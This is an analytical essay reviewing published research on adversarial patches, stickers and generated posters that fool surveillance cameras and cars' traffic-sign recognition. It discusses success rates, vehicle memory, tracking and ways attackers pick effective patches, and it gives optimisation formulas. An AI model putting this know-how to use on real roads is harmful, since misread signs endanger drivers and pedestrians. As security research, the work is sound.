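A second camera makes hiding harder because a pattern on someone's chest is hidden from a camera behind them. *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing* (2025) describes typical deployed systems as a mix of visible and infrared cameras that send video to a central platform, where software or people analyse it. Carscoops reports that Flock cameras also use a car's heat signature. An ordinary print is designed only for visible light, while the clothing in the 2025 paper is designed to deceive both kinds of camera.

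A hiding patch removes the alert or the database entry, but the camera still records video that people can watch. How much that matters depends on what the attacker wants. Police use detection software to search far more video than anyone could watch, so a car that never enters the index will probably escape routine tracking. A patch helps a burglar less, because investigators know where and when to look after a break-in, and someone wearing a loud adversarial print is easy to spot.

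## Do patches fool driver assistance in cars on sale?

Researchers have tested patches more thoroughly on cars than on surveillance cameras. They tested traffic-sign recognition, in which a camera behind the windscreen reads road signs and the car displays them to the driver. Wang and colleagues found that at least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States offer this feature. Some cars can also use the sign to set their speed, so a misread sign may change how fast the car drives.

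Patches for road signs are universal in a fairly narrow sense. An attacker designs each patch for one kind of sign, such as a stop sign, and it has to work on any road and from a range of distances and angles.

### Four recent models

Wang and colleagues ran the largest test. They borrowed or rented four cars from model years 2023 and 2024. To protect the manufacturers, they say only that the cars were among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits, and one recognised both, so the team had five functions to attack.

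They chose three published hiding attacks that had already transferred between open detectors in physical tests: RP2 (2018), SIB (2019) and FTE, from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2022). No code was available for any of them, so the team rebuilt each attack from its paper and consulted the original researchers. They computed every attack on two surrogates, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, for a stop sign and a 25 mph sign, which made 12 patches.

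The tests took place on the roof of a parking structure. The team drove each car towards the sign at 5 mph from about 50 metres away, three times for each patch. They measured success at the system level, so an attack on a stop sign succeeded only if the car never displayed the sign before reaching it, and an attack on a speed limit sign succeeded only if the car did not display the limit as it passed. All the cars recognised the unaltered signs every time.

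The table shows the number of runs, out of three, in which the sign stayed hidden. The last column gives the transfer rate between open models, as reported in each attack's original paper.

| Attack | Surrogate | Car 1, stop | Car 2, stop | Car 2, 25 mph | Car 3, 25 mph | Car 4, 25 mph | Original transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | YOLO v5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18.9% |
| RP2 | Faster R-CNN | 0 | **3** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18.9% |
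| SIB | YOLO v5 | 0 | **3** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 46.1% |
| SIB | Faster R-CNN | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 46.1% |
| FTE | YOLO v5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 89.8% |
| FTE | Faster R-CNN | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 89.8% |

The attack never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations. In the other two, it hid the stop sign from car 2 in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers.

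Those papers' figures did not predict which attacks would work on a car. FTE had by far the highest transfer rate but failed in all 30 runs, while RP2 had the lowest but hid the stop sign from car 2 in three of six runs. The choice of surrogate also mattered, since RP2 worked only when computed on Faster R-CNN and SIB only when computed on YOLO v5. Car 2 read the 25 mph sign correctly in all 18 runs with a patch, so its weakness did not extend to all sign recognition.

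The drop from 51.6% to 6.67% partly reflects a change in scoring, not only weak transfer. Earlier papers mostly scored single frames, while Wang and colleagues scored whole drives. Three of the four cars also remember what they have detected (spatial memorization), so a single detection can defeat a hiding patch. A patch that works in most frames can therefore score well frame by frame and still fail over a whole drive.

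### How much the four-car test can show

Three runs are too few to establish the success rate of any one patch. If an attack works with probability *p* on each independent run, the chance that it fails three times in a row is

$$P(\text{three failures}) = (1-p)^3$$

An attack that works half the time would fail three times in a row in 12.5% of tests, so some of the patches with zeros in the table could still be fairly effective. An attack that works only 37% of the time would succeed three times in a row in about one test out of 20. The zeros are more convincing together, because they cover 84 runs. If the true success rate in those runs averaged 5%, the chance of seeing no successes would be only about 1%. However, that calculation treats the runs as independent, and repeated runs with the same car and patch on the same afternoon are not. Wang and colleagues explain that 30 runs per patch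 would take at least ten hours, during which the light would change.

The low speed probably made hiding harder. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph and less than 4 seconds at 30 mph, so the test gave each camera about six times as many chances to detect the sign as it would have on an ordinary street. But faster driving blurs the image, which could weaken a patch. The test was also run only in sunny afternoon light, and lighting can affect how well a patch works. In tests by Jia and colleagues on YOLO v5, one hiding pattern's success rate fell below 70% at some distances at night, apparently because of reflections.

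The attacks probably did not fail because they were poorly reproduced. On the surrogates, the rebuilt versions of RP2 and FTE scored within three percentage points of the originals, and the rebuilt SIB scored 24 points higher. But these are white-box scores, so the copies may still transfer less well than the originals did. Maps do not explain the failures either, because the signs stood on a roof for an afternoon and no map could have included them.

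Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is too generous because it counts all sales of all five possible brands, although the team tested only one model from each of four brands. Leaving out the untested brand would reduce the share to between 19% and 30%, depending on which brand it was. Other models from the tested brands may also use different cameras or software.

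It is not known why car 2 was so bad at recognising altered stop signs. Wang and colleagues suggest that its manufacturer may have wanted few false alarms, or that its software may be older than the models academics use. A detector set to avoid false alarms needs more evidence before it reports a sign, which would make signs easier to hide.

### An earlier success on one car

Jia and colleagues had reported a success with FTE on a real car. They computed patterns on a YOLO v5 detector trained on Chinese road signs, printed altered 40 km/h signs to official specifications, and drove an unnamed 2021 car past them. For hiding, they minimised

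$$\frac{c}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{1}{1-P_i^{\,j}} \;+\; \lVert x'-x\rVert_2^2$$

*P* is the detector's probability that box *j* in training picture *i* contains an object, *n* is the number of pictures, and *k* is the number of boxes used from each. The fraction grows steeply as *P* approaches 1, so the optimisation concentrates on the boxes with the highest probabilities. The last term keeps the altered sign *x′* close to the original *x*, and the constant *c* sets the balance between the two aims.

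A second pattern was meant to make the car mistake the sign for any other sign. With either pattern, the car failed to display the 40 km/h limit. Jia and colleagues call this life-threatening, which seems too strong for a number missing from a display. They do not report that the second pattern made the car show a wrong limit, so the two attacks had the same effect on the dashboard. Wang and colleagues confirmed with Jia's team that it had tried each attack only once.

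The two studies used different cars and different signs, so their results do not contradict each other. But one success on one car is weak evidence about cars in general, and the 30 failures of the rebuilt FTE suggest that the first car was unusual or its result was lucky.

Jia and colleagues also made patterns for an appearing attack but did not report trying them on the car. On four other open detectors, their hiding pattern succeeded in 71% to 98% of frames and their appearing pattern in 12% to 55%. They argue that an appearing attack is harder to carry out on an unknown model because it has to imitate the features of a particular sign, while a hiding attack only has to destroy a sign's features.

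### Misread speed limits

An attacker may instead want the car to read one speed limit as another. Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues tried this at Harman, a company that supplies car electronics, in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019). They used their own classifiers to produce about 1,500 altered speed signs. To avoid printing them all, they displayed the signs on a television, photographed the screen from various distances and angles, and ran the photos through a different classifier. They kept about 100 signs that fooled this classifier in more than 90% of the positions where it could read the unaltered sign, then chose a smaller set by hand to print.

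On a test track, at 30 to 70 km/h, about 40% of the printed signs fooled an unnamed car, and those signs worked on almost every lap. The team knew nothing about the car's software, so this is strong evidence that transfer to a closed product is possible. But the team had screened the signs heavily, so the 40% rate can't be assumed for such signs in general. They had initially expected fewer than 5% to transfer.

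They also defined success unusually, counting signs that made the recognition system freeze for about a minute but not signs that the car ignored. Wang and colleagues would have counted an ignored sign as a successful hiding attack.

The next year, the security company McAfee reported a simpler attack in *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). Its team tuned four stickers against a classifier it had built around a webcam, then tried stickers on a 35 mph sign in front of two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X. Both used a camera system from Mobileye, a large supplier, with an EyeQ3 chip. The car read the sign as 85 mph. The team removed stickers until only a two-inch strip of black tape remained, which lengthened the middle bar of the 3, and the car still displayed 85.

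The error also affected the car's speed. On a Tesla with an early version of the company's cruise control, the driver could double-tap a lever to set the cruising speed to the limit the car had read. When the tester did this, the car accelerated towards 85 mph until the tester braked.

This was probably not a case of transfer. The lab classifier still read the sign correctly when the team put stickers in random places or covered part of the sign, and fooling it took four stickers in particular positions. The camera was fooled by a single strip that no algorithm had designed. The errors also differed. In the lab examples that McAfee shows, the classifier read a 35 as a 45, while the camera read it as an 85. The stickers did work on the Tesla almost immediately, as one would expect if the camera and the classifier shared a weakness.

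A 3 with a longer middle bar looks somewhat like an 8, so the camera probably just misread an altered digit. That is still a fault, because people can easily read the sign correctly. The Drive stresses that the team looked for changes that would leave the sign recognisable as 35. But anyone with a roll of tape and access to the car could have found the fault without a surrogate model, so it is weak evidence of how well optimised patches transfer.

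The result is also old. McAfee could not fool a 2020 car with Mobileye's latest camera, although it describes this testing as "very limited". Mobileye told the team that newer versions handle such cases. But Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at Duke University, told Fortune (2020) that the weakness was common to the systems behind self-driving cars, not specific to Tesla or Mobileye. The tests by Wang and colleagues only partly support this, since they found a weakness in one of five functions.

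### Signs made with image generators

Appearing attacks have more recently used text-to-image models, which produce a picture from a written description. For NDD, an attack published in 2024, researchers asked such models for stop signs without some of their usual features, such as the colour, the shape or the word "STOP". Object detectors often still reported a stop sign where most people did not see one.

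The researchers printed 11 of these pictures on ordinary paper and showed them to the windscreen camera of a Tesla Model 3. Eight appeared on the car's display as stop signs, even though some were blue, purple or green. The team had picked pictures that open detectors scored highly, without optimising them against any detector. They tried each picture once and found the effect unreliable at different distances. They therefore doubted that it was an immediate threat to a fast-moving car.

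If people also take a picture for a stop sign, it is a counterfeit rather than an adversarial patch. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 121 people for *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. The respondents saw a real stop sign in 90% of ordinary pictures, 68% of NDD pictures that kept the word "STOP", and 26% of NDD pictures without it.

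Ma and colleagues then added optimisation. An image generator starts from random noise and turns it into a picture step by step. Their method, DiffSign, adjusts that starting noise and part of the text input instead of the finished pixels, so the result still looks like a coherent picture, such as a sign with a ghost painted on it. It minimises

$$L = L_s + \lambda L_d, \qquad L_d = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{b\in C}\big(\max(0,\ \tau - s_b)\big)^2$$

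In the second formula, *C* is the set of boxes that best overlap the picture, *s_b* is the surrogate's score for the target sign in box *b*, and *τ* is the surrogate's detection threshold. *L_d* falls to zero once every score reaches *τ*, so the method gains nothing by fitting the surrogate more closely. *L_s* measures how much the picture differs from the requested decoration, and *λ* weights the two parts.

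The team used YOLO v5 as the surrogate to make 60-centimetre posters imitating a 5 km/h speed limit sign and a "Children Crossing" sign, then tested them on two cars from unnamed leading brands. They drove past ten times in each scenario, with the poster either straight ahead or to one side, and moved the car away between runs to clear its memory. The cars displayed the false sign in 97% of all runs.

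This is the highest success rate in any of the repeated tests on cars. The posters also transferred well between open detectors. In digital tests with stop signs, DiffSign succeeded in 42% to 100% of pictures on eight detectors. SIB, which alters individual pixels, succeeded in 99% of pictures on its own surrogate detector but at most 20% on the others. Ma and colleagues say they do not understand why their posters transfer so well.

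One possible reason is that the posters keep much of a real sign's design. In one version of the method, the generator starts from a picture of a genuine 5 km/h sign and replaces the number with something else, such as a robot. A camera might accept anything that looks enough like a sign, which would make the optimisation unnecessary. The optimisation was necessary on YOLO v5, where removing *L_d* cut the success rate from above 80% to below 1%. Ma and colleagues do not report the same comparison on the cars, and the NDD pictures fooled a Tesla without any optimisation.

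The tests on cars also recorded only what the display showed. The evidence that DiffSign can make a vehicle brake comes from a simulator, where a false stop sign stopped the vehicle in all ten runs.

### Why the results differ so much

The table leaves out projected images of signs because they are not printed patterns, and Tencent's 2019 research on Tesla's Autopilot because it relied on reverse-engineering the car.

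| Study | Product | Access | Goal | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morgulis and colleagues | One unnamed car | Transfer, after screening about 1,500 signs on another classifier | Misread a speed limit | Several laps at 30–70 km/h | About 40% of printed signs worked |
| McAfee | Two 2016 Teslas with EyeQ3 | Transfer, then trial and error on the cars | Read 35 as 85 | Repeated, no rate in the article | Worked with one strip of tape |
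| Jia and colleagues | One unnamed 2021 car | Transfer | Hide or misread a 40 km/h sign | One per attack | Both worked |
| NDD (2024) | Tesla Model 3 | Pictures chosen by open detectors' scores | False stop sign | One for each of 11 pictures | 8 of 11 worked |
| Wang and colleagues | Four models from 2023–24 | Transfer | Hide a stop or 25 mph sign | Three for each of 30 combinations | 2 of 30 combinations worked |
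| Ma and colleagues | Two unnamed cars | Transfer | False 5 km/h or "Children Crossing" sign | Ten per scenario | 97% of runs |

The attacker's goal probably explains a good part of the spread in results. A hiding patch has to work throughout the approach, while a false sign may need only one brief detection. The claim that patches seldom work on closed products (line 4 of the argument for low risk) is therefore fairly well supported for hiding attacks on recent cars. It is much less well supported for appearing attacks, which succeeded in most trials on all three cars where researchers tried them.

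Selective reporting may also explain some of it. Most of these teams were demonstrating their own attack, and could easily leave a car out of the paper if the attack failed on it. Wang and colleagues tested other people's attacks on several cars and published the failures. Many papers also don't include tests on a production car. *SwitchPatch* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes a patch that stays harmless until a coloured light or a nearby traffic cone activates it, but its physical experiments used an unmanned ground vehicle.

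The appearing attacks are the ones that most need an independent test. Ma and colleagues plan to release their code and posters, so another team could drive a wider range of cars past the posters. The test should include similar posters made without the detection term, to find out whether the cars respond to the optimised pattern or to anything that looks enough like a sign.

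## Why can a patch fool a detector but not the product?

Patches that hid signs from open detectors rarely hid them from cars, while posters that imitated signs fooled cars in most trials. Wang and colleagues think spatial memorization may be a major reason the hiding patches failed, because a car that remembers signs needs to detect each one only once. By the same reasoning, the car would also remember a false sign after detecting it once.

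### The memory experiment

The team parked each of its four cars, displayed an ordinary sign at the roadside for one or three seconds, and then hid it. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, the team drove the car past the spot where the sign had been. If the car had stored a speed limit, the limit would appear on its display as it passed that spot, while a stored stop sign would stay on the display until then.

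Cars 2, 3 and 4 still had the sign in memory after a minute. Car 1, which recognises only stop signs, dropped it in all 18 runs. Ordinary tracking software typically drops an object within three seconds of last detecting it, so the other three cars must have stored the sign's position as well as its type.

A new speed limit applies only from the sign onwards, so these cars wait until they are about halfway past the sign before displaying it. By then the windscreen camera can no longer see the sign, so the car has to store what it read. The cars were probably designed this way for that reason rather than for security.

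### From single frames to a whole approach

Suppose a car can detect an unaltered sign from a distance *d* and approaches it at speed *v*. Let *t* be the shortest time the car needs to detect a sign and store it. The car travels *vt* metres in that time, so it has *m* = *d*/(*vt*) chances to store the sign as it approaches.

A hiding attack has to succeed at every one of these chances. If they are independent, its overall success rate is the product of the *m* separate rates. Researchers, however, usually divide the approach into *n* equal segments, such as 0–5 metres and 5–10 metres, and measure the share of frames in which the attack works in each. Each measured rate then has to stand for *m*/*n* chances, which gives the exponent in the formula by Wang and colleagues:

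$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(f_{\text{HA}}^{\,i}\big)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}$$

Here *f*_HA is the hiding rate measured in segment *i*. An appearing attack, with measured rates *f*_AA, fails only if it fails at every chance, so its system-level success rate is

$$\text{SysAA} = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1-f_{\text{AA}}^{\,i}\big)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}$$

If an attack works in half of all frames and a car has five chances to detect a sign, hiding a real sign requires the attack to work all five times, which happens on 0.5⁵, or 3.1%, of approaches, while creating a fake one requires it to work only once, which happens on 96.9%. A conventional test would score both attacks at 50%. When the measured rates are equal, the system-level success rate for creating a sign (SysAA) is never lower than the rate for hiding one (SysHA), because any attack that works every time also works at least once.

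The effect of attacks that change a sign's reading, such as making a 35 look like an 85, is harder to predict. Wang and colleagues point out that it depends on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one in the car's memory. If it does, the car has to misread the sign at close range for the attack to succeed; otherwise, the car has to misread the sign when it first sees it. Nobody has reported which rule the cars follow.

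The results also depend heavily on *t*, which the team did not measure. One second was enough for the three cars, so *t* is at most one second, but it could be as short as a single frame, or 0.05 seconds at 20 frames per second. A 30-metre approach at 30 mph lasts about 2.2 seconds. If a patch hides a sign 90% of the time in every segment of that approach, SysHA is about 79% when *t* is one second. It is about 1% when *t* is 0.05 seconds, because the car then gets about 45 chances to detect the sign. The same patch could therefore be fairly reliable or almost useless, depending on the value of *t*, which the attacker cannot look up.

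### The old results recalculated

Wang and colleagues printed stop-sign attacks from earlier papers, measured them outdoors at up to 30 metres, and applied the two formulas. They did not know *t*, so they averaged the results over 20 values from 0.05 to 1 second and over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph. In the table, "transferred" means an average over six open detectors that the attacker did not use to compute the pattern.

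| Attack | Average share of frames | System-level estimate |
|---|---|---|
| RP2, hiding, white-box | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB, hiding, white-box | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE, hiding, white-box | 47.5% | 5.2% |
| All three, hiding, transferred | 39.1% | 12.6% |
| SIB, appearing, white-box | 29.1% | 87.6% |
| SIB, appearing, transferred | 31.7% | 64.2% |

SIB's white-box hiding attack has three times the per-frame success rate of its appearing attack, but the appearing attack has the higher estimated success rate at the system level. Weak transfer may therefore protect much less against appearing attacks than the usual figures imply, since a pattern that works in under a third of frames may still make the display show a false sign.

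The estimates are rough, however, and do not predict how any particular car would behave. For SIB's white-box hiding attack at 30 mph, the measured rates give a SysHA of about 70% if *t* is one second and less than 0.1% if *t* is 0.05 seconds. The published figure of 45.1% is an average over that range.

RP2's 56.8% is also misleading because YOLO v2 often missed the sign even without a patch. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper from the same laboratory, reports the same RP2 rates at each distance, along with YOLO v2's results on an unaltered sign. YOLO v2 never detected the unaltered sign from beyond 20 metres and missed it about 50% of the time over the same 30 metres, so the patch added only about 7 percentage points. SysHA avoids this problem because multiplying by a hiding rate of 100% changes nothing.

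### How much does memory explain?

Wang and colleagues consider their 12.6% estimate for transferred hiding attacks fairly close to the 6.67% success rate in their tests on cars. They infer that memory may be a major cause of the failures. The comparison is weak because the estimate assumes speeds of 25 to 35 mph, but they drove the cars at 5 mph. At that speed, a patch that hid the sign 39% of the time in every segment would succeed on only about three approaches in a million, even if *t* were one second.

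The results for individual cars fit the memory explanation even less well. Car 1 resisted every patch despite having no spatial memory, while car 2, the only car that any patch fooled, does have it. The scoring may partly explain why car 1 did so well, since even a brief display of the stop sign counted as a failed attack. But car 1 still had to detect the sign with each of the six patches, and memory can't have helped. The simplest explanation is that the patches transferred poorly to its detector, and the same may be true of cars 3 and 4.

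Both formulas also assume that the chances are independent, which is doubtful. *The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety arguments for automated driving, contrasts two causes of repeated errors in locating an oncoming car. Errors caused by rain or snow can be independent from one frame to the next, but those caused by the reflectance of the car's surface are not, because the surface is the same in every frame. A patch is also a fixed surface, so if it fools a detector in one frame, it will probably fool it in the next.

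The tests on cars also suggest that an attack's results in successive frames are dependent. In each of the 30 combinations, the attack either failed in all three runs or succeeded in all three, whereas chance in individual frames would probably have produced some mixed results. If the dependence were complete, an attack would work in every frame of an approach or in none. One that works half the time would then hide a sign on half of all approaches and create one on half, instead of the 3% and 97% calculated for independent frames. The real figures probably lie between these two cases. Hiding a sign is still no easier than making one appear, but the gap may be much smaller than the formulas imply.

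### Tracking

Software that controls a car usually adds a tracker, which also keeps objects in memory, but only for a limited time. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019; a different team from FTE's) describes the usual rules. The tracker starts tracking an object after *H* detections in a row and drops it after *R* misses in a row. At 30 frames per second, the recommended settings are *H* = 6 and *R* = 60. If frames are independent, a patch that hides an object in 98% of them has only about a 30% chance of hiding it for 60 in a row.

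*SoK* (2022), a survey of attacks on self-driving software, simulates a car whose tracker drops a stop sign after the detector misses it for two seconds. The ShapeShifter attack hid the sign in more than 90% of frames within 10 metres. In the versions where only the camera could detect the sign, the car ran the stop sign in every run at 10 mph but stopped in every run at 15 to 30 mph. A car covers about 9 metres in two seconds at 10 mph and 27 metres at 30 mph, so the tracker had time to drop the sign only at the lowest speed. Driving slowly therefore helps a hiding attack against a tracker, the opposite of its effect against spatial memorization.

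Wang, Luo and colleagues combined real patches with a simulated car. They filmed printed stop signs from 45 to 4 metres away, measured how often open detectors found them, and fed those rates into a driving simulation that included a tracker, a planner and brakes. At 25 to 35 mph, none of the five combinations of attack and detector made the car run the sign. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites this work as showing that attacks with over 70% misdetection can fail in a full system. That figure is RP2's 71%, but YOLO v2 missed the unaltered sign about 66% of the time over the same distances, a difference of only about five percentage points. The example therefore exaggerates the gap between detector and product, although the gap is real.

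The team then designed patches to work against the whole car. A car has to detect a stop sign before it reaches its braking distance, which is about 20 metres at 35 mph, so hiding the sign closer than that achieves little. They trained the patches only for the range between the braking distance and the point where the detector first finds the sign. Earlier attacks had sampled all sizes of sign equally in training, but the team matched the sampling to how long a moving car sees each size. A sign's width in the picture, *s*, is inversely proportional to its distance, so a car moving at constant speed spends time at each size in proportion to 1/*s*².

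With both changes, the car ran the stop sign in about 70% of runs on average, up from zero. At 35 mph, one of the new patches caused a violation in all ten runs, although YOLO v5 detected the sign in more than 80% of frames at every distance within 15 metres. SysHA would be zero for that patch, because the patch's hiding rate was 0% between 5 and 10 metres. SysHA estimates whether the system ever registers a sign, not whether the car stops in time.

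These were white-box attacks, so they don't show that such patches would transfer to a closed product. The simulator also dropped detections at random in each frame, which assumes that misses in different frames are independent. That is doubtful, and if real misses tend to last several frames in a row, a tracker should be easier to defeat than it was in the simulation. Tracking also protects some objects less well than others. In simulations with pedestrians wearing an adversarial T-shirt, the car hit them in about 47% of runs with the original pattern and 82% with the redesigned one.

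An attacker can also exploit the tracker, which uses an object's past movement to predict where it will be next. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* describes a patch that removes the real box around an object and creates a false one slightly to the side. The tracker registers the shift as movement and keeps predicting movement in that direction. A parked car can then seem to pull out into the road, or a car in front can seem to leave it. The false track can last for *R* frames after the attack ends, and the tracker does not follow the real object until the detector has found it *H* times.

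Attacking three frames this way worked nearly 100% of the time, compared with at most 25% for attacks that only hid the object. But the team altered recorded video, had full access to the detector, and optimised the patch for the frames it attacked. A single printed patch would have to produce the right sequence of errors by itself. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) proposes doing this with a fixed vehicle pattern whose effect grows over three frames as the viewing angle changes.

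### False signs and the time to react

Trackers also make appearing attacks harder, because one false detection is no longer enough. Suppose a detector has an independent 30% chance of registering a false sign in each frame of a 2.2-second approach filmed at 20 frames per second. It will almost certainly register the sign at least once, but the chance of four detections in a row is only about 22%. *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network* (2024), which studies fake images injected into a car's internal network, also assumes that a car stops only after detecting a sign continuously for long enough.

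An image can fool a product even if it appears only briefly. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021), road signs flashed on a billboard fooled a Tesla after 0.42 seconds and a Mobileye system after 0.125 seconds. These were pictures of signs, with no adversarial pattern. *bAdvertisement* (2022) found that printed pictures can work too: a Mobileye 630 PRO, a driver-assistance unit, read a sign embedded in a printed advertisement as a real one. A print also stays in view much longer than a flashed image.

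Distance matters more if the attacker wants the car to brake. Ma and colleagues tested false stop signs in a simulator. Their own DiffSign poster stopped the car every time, but signs from two older attacks, SIB and NDD, never did. They say the car detected the older signs too late to react. In a separate outdoor test with YOLO v3, SIB's sign worked only from about 15 metres, while DiffSign's worked from 30 metres.

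This makes SysAA a limited measure of an attack's value. The SIB attack nests a small pattern for short range inside a larger one for long range. When Wang and colleagues applied this idea to RP2, the average share of frames rose from 68% to 83%, while SysAA rose only from 98.2% to 100%. They conclude that such refinements add little once a car has spatial memory. That is reasonable if the aim is to put a sign on the display, but extra range could still matter if the aim is to stop the car.

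### Other sensors and maps

A printed pattern affects cameras but not lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Combining the two should therefore help a car resist patches, though how much depends on the method. In *Fusion is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) attacked six open models that combine camera and lidar data, and one that uses only cameras. Patches attached to an object lowered its average detection score from 0.728 to 0.156, although the lidar data were unaltered. Most of these models merge features from both sensors before detecting objects, so camera errors can affect the combined result.

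A patch on the road made one model miss nearby objects but did not affect another. These results show that lidar does not guarantee protection. But Cheng and colleagues had full access to the models, so the results do not show that a transferred patch would defeat lidar.

*ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety* (2020) indicates how much lidar can help when software combines detections from different sensors. In simulations of Apollo, Baidu's self-driving system, malware altered the camera feed at chosen moments. The simulated car crashed in 32% of runs when the malware hid a vehicle and in 83% when it hid a pedestrian. Hiding a pedestrian also typically took only 14 altered frames, compared with 48 for a vehicle. Lidar detected vehicles from further away than pedestrians. When the sensors disagreed about a distant pedestrian, the software also took longer to confirm that anyone was there,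 which helped the attacker. Malware can alter an image far more freely than a patch can, so a printed patch would probably cause crashes much less often.

For traffic signs, a map can be a stronger check. In one version of the *SoK* simulation, the software used a map only to estimate the distance to the stop sign, and ShapeShifter still made the car run the sign in every trial at 10 mph. When the software also took the sign itself from the map, the car stopped every time. This doesn't work for signs that aren't on the map, such as a temporary speed limit at roadworks. A map protects against false signs only if the software rejects signs that are missing from it, which would also make the software ignore some real ones.

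Many cars may have neither protection for sign recognition. Wang and colleagues checked websites and manuals for 13 leading brands that offer the feature. For 12 of them, including all those they tested, they found no evidence that the car combines the camera with another source. Manuals leave out technical details, so some of these cars may use maps anyway.

### Camera processing

Printing and filming a patch weakens it before any of this software runs. In the reconstructed shop, this cut the white-box patches' hiding rate for snacks from 91% to 69% and their appearing rate from 35% to 24%. When a product has several chances to detect each object, a modest loss like this can ruin a hiding attack but leave an appearing attack largely intact. With five independent chances, a hiding attack has to succeed every time, so its success rate would fall from 62% to 16%. An appearing attack has to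 succeed only once, so its rate would fall from 88% to 75%.

Darkness has a similar effect. Ma and colleagues' false stop sign was detected in 85% of frames in sunshine and 48% at night, but five independent chances at 48% would still give a 96% chance of at least one detection. Camera processing can also help an attacker who knows the hardware, as shown by the patterns designed to fool a classifier behind one image processor.

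## Can a patch with weak average transfer defeat a particular product?

In the tests on cars, hiding patches worked in 2 of 30 combinations of patch and sign-reading function. That is an average, and an attacker can make several patches, try each one on a unit they have bought, and keep whichever works best. The step from "patches seldom work on closed products" (line 4) to "the risk to closed products is low" (line 5) therefore fails for any product that one of the attacker's patches can beat.

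### The best of six patches

Wang and colleagues tried six patches on each of five functions, and both successes came on car 2's stop-sign recognition. An attacker who tried all six patches would therefore have beaten one of the five functions, or 20%, three times the average success rate of a single patch.

If each patch works with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* patches works is

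$$P(\text{at least one works}) = 1-(1-p)^k$$

With *p* = 2/30 and *k* = 6, this comes to about 34%, well above the 20% observed. The likely explanation is that failures are correlated, so a function that resists one patch tends to resist the others too. Suppose that patches work a third of the time on car 2's stop-sign function and never on the other four. The average is still 6.67%. Six tries would beat the weak function 91% of the time and the others never, for an average of 18%. In general, if *p_j* is the success rate on target *j*, *p̄* is the mean of these rates and *n* is the number of targets, then

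$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[1-(1-p_j)^k\big] \;\le\; 1-(1-\bar{p})^k$$

The more the targets differ in vulnerability, the less an attacker gains on average from making extra patches. If each patch had an independent 6.67% chance of beating any chosen function, 44 patches would give a 95% chance of beating it. If four of the five functions are immune, extra patches will never beat those four, but a few tries will beat the fifth.

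Five targets are too few to show which explanation is right. Even if each function had an independent 34% chance of being defeated, about 45% of such tests would show no more than one defeat among the five. Two successes scattered at random over the 30 combinations would land on the same function 17% of the time. The 20% figure is also very uncertain, since one success in five is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 72%.

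### Do failures really cluster?

Tests on open models suggest that a weak average can hide stronger transfer between particular pairs of models. In *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023) tested transfer between 48 image classifiers. Their score is 1 if a transferred attack needs as little distortion as a white-box attack, and 0 if it needs as much as an attack that uses only the target's answers. Averaged over surrogates, the models used to create the attacks, the score was below zero. With the best surrogate for each target, it was positive but still below 0.5.

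Some target networks, notably one trained to resist attacks, were hard to fool with attacks built on almost any surrogate, while the ResNet family was fairly easy to fool. Images that needed heavy distortion under one attack also tended to need it under the others.

Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, found similar clustering among altered versions of the same picture. They made 100 versions of each of 1,000 handwritten digits and tested them on 100 networks. The standard deviation of the transfer rate was 0.02 among versions of the same digit and 0.18 over the whole set. Both studies altered whole images digitally, so the numbers don't apply to printed patches. If patches behave similarly, an attacker would do better to try a few very different designs than many near-copies of one.

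### Testing before the attack

Katzir and Elovici argue, reassuringly, that real attackers often can't risk failure and nobody can predict whether a given example will fool a given target. Someone trying to get past an airport's face recognition, for example, would not accept even an 80% chance of success. In one experiment, they made matching examples on two surrogates that differed only in their random starting weights. If we leave out examples that fooled no target, the two versions had the same outcome only 27% of the time.

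Their method deliberately produces examples that only just fool the surrogate, however, and small differences between networks matter most for those. Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022), in *Ranking the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, had more success at prediction. They make examples on one surrogate and rank them by the share of other surrogates that each one fools:

$$S(x') = \frac{1}{|F_0|}\sum_{f\in F_0}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x')\neq y\big]$$

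Here *F*₀ is the set of extra surrogates, *y* is the correct label, and the bracket equals 1 if the surrogate *f* misclassifies the altered image *x′*. Using the top-ranked examples raised the success rate from about 20% to near the best that any ranking could achieve, and to 100% in some settings. Morgulis and colleagues similarly screened their road signs on a second classifier.

A ranking still gives only a probability, but a test on a purchased unit gives direct evidence about the product, because copies with the same software normally run the same network. The attacker then no longer has to predict transfer from surrogates, which largely answers Katzir and Elovici's objection. Testing privately also avoids the risk of detection that Levy and colleagues warn comes with trial and error on the victim's own system.

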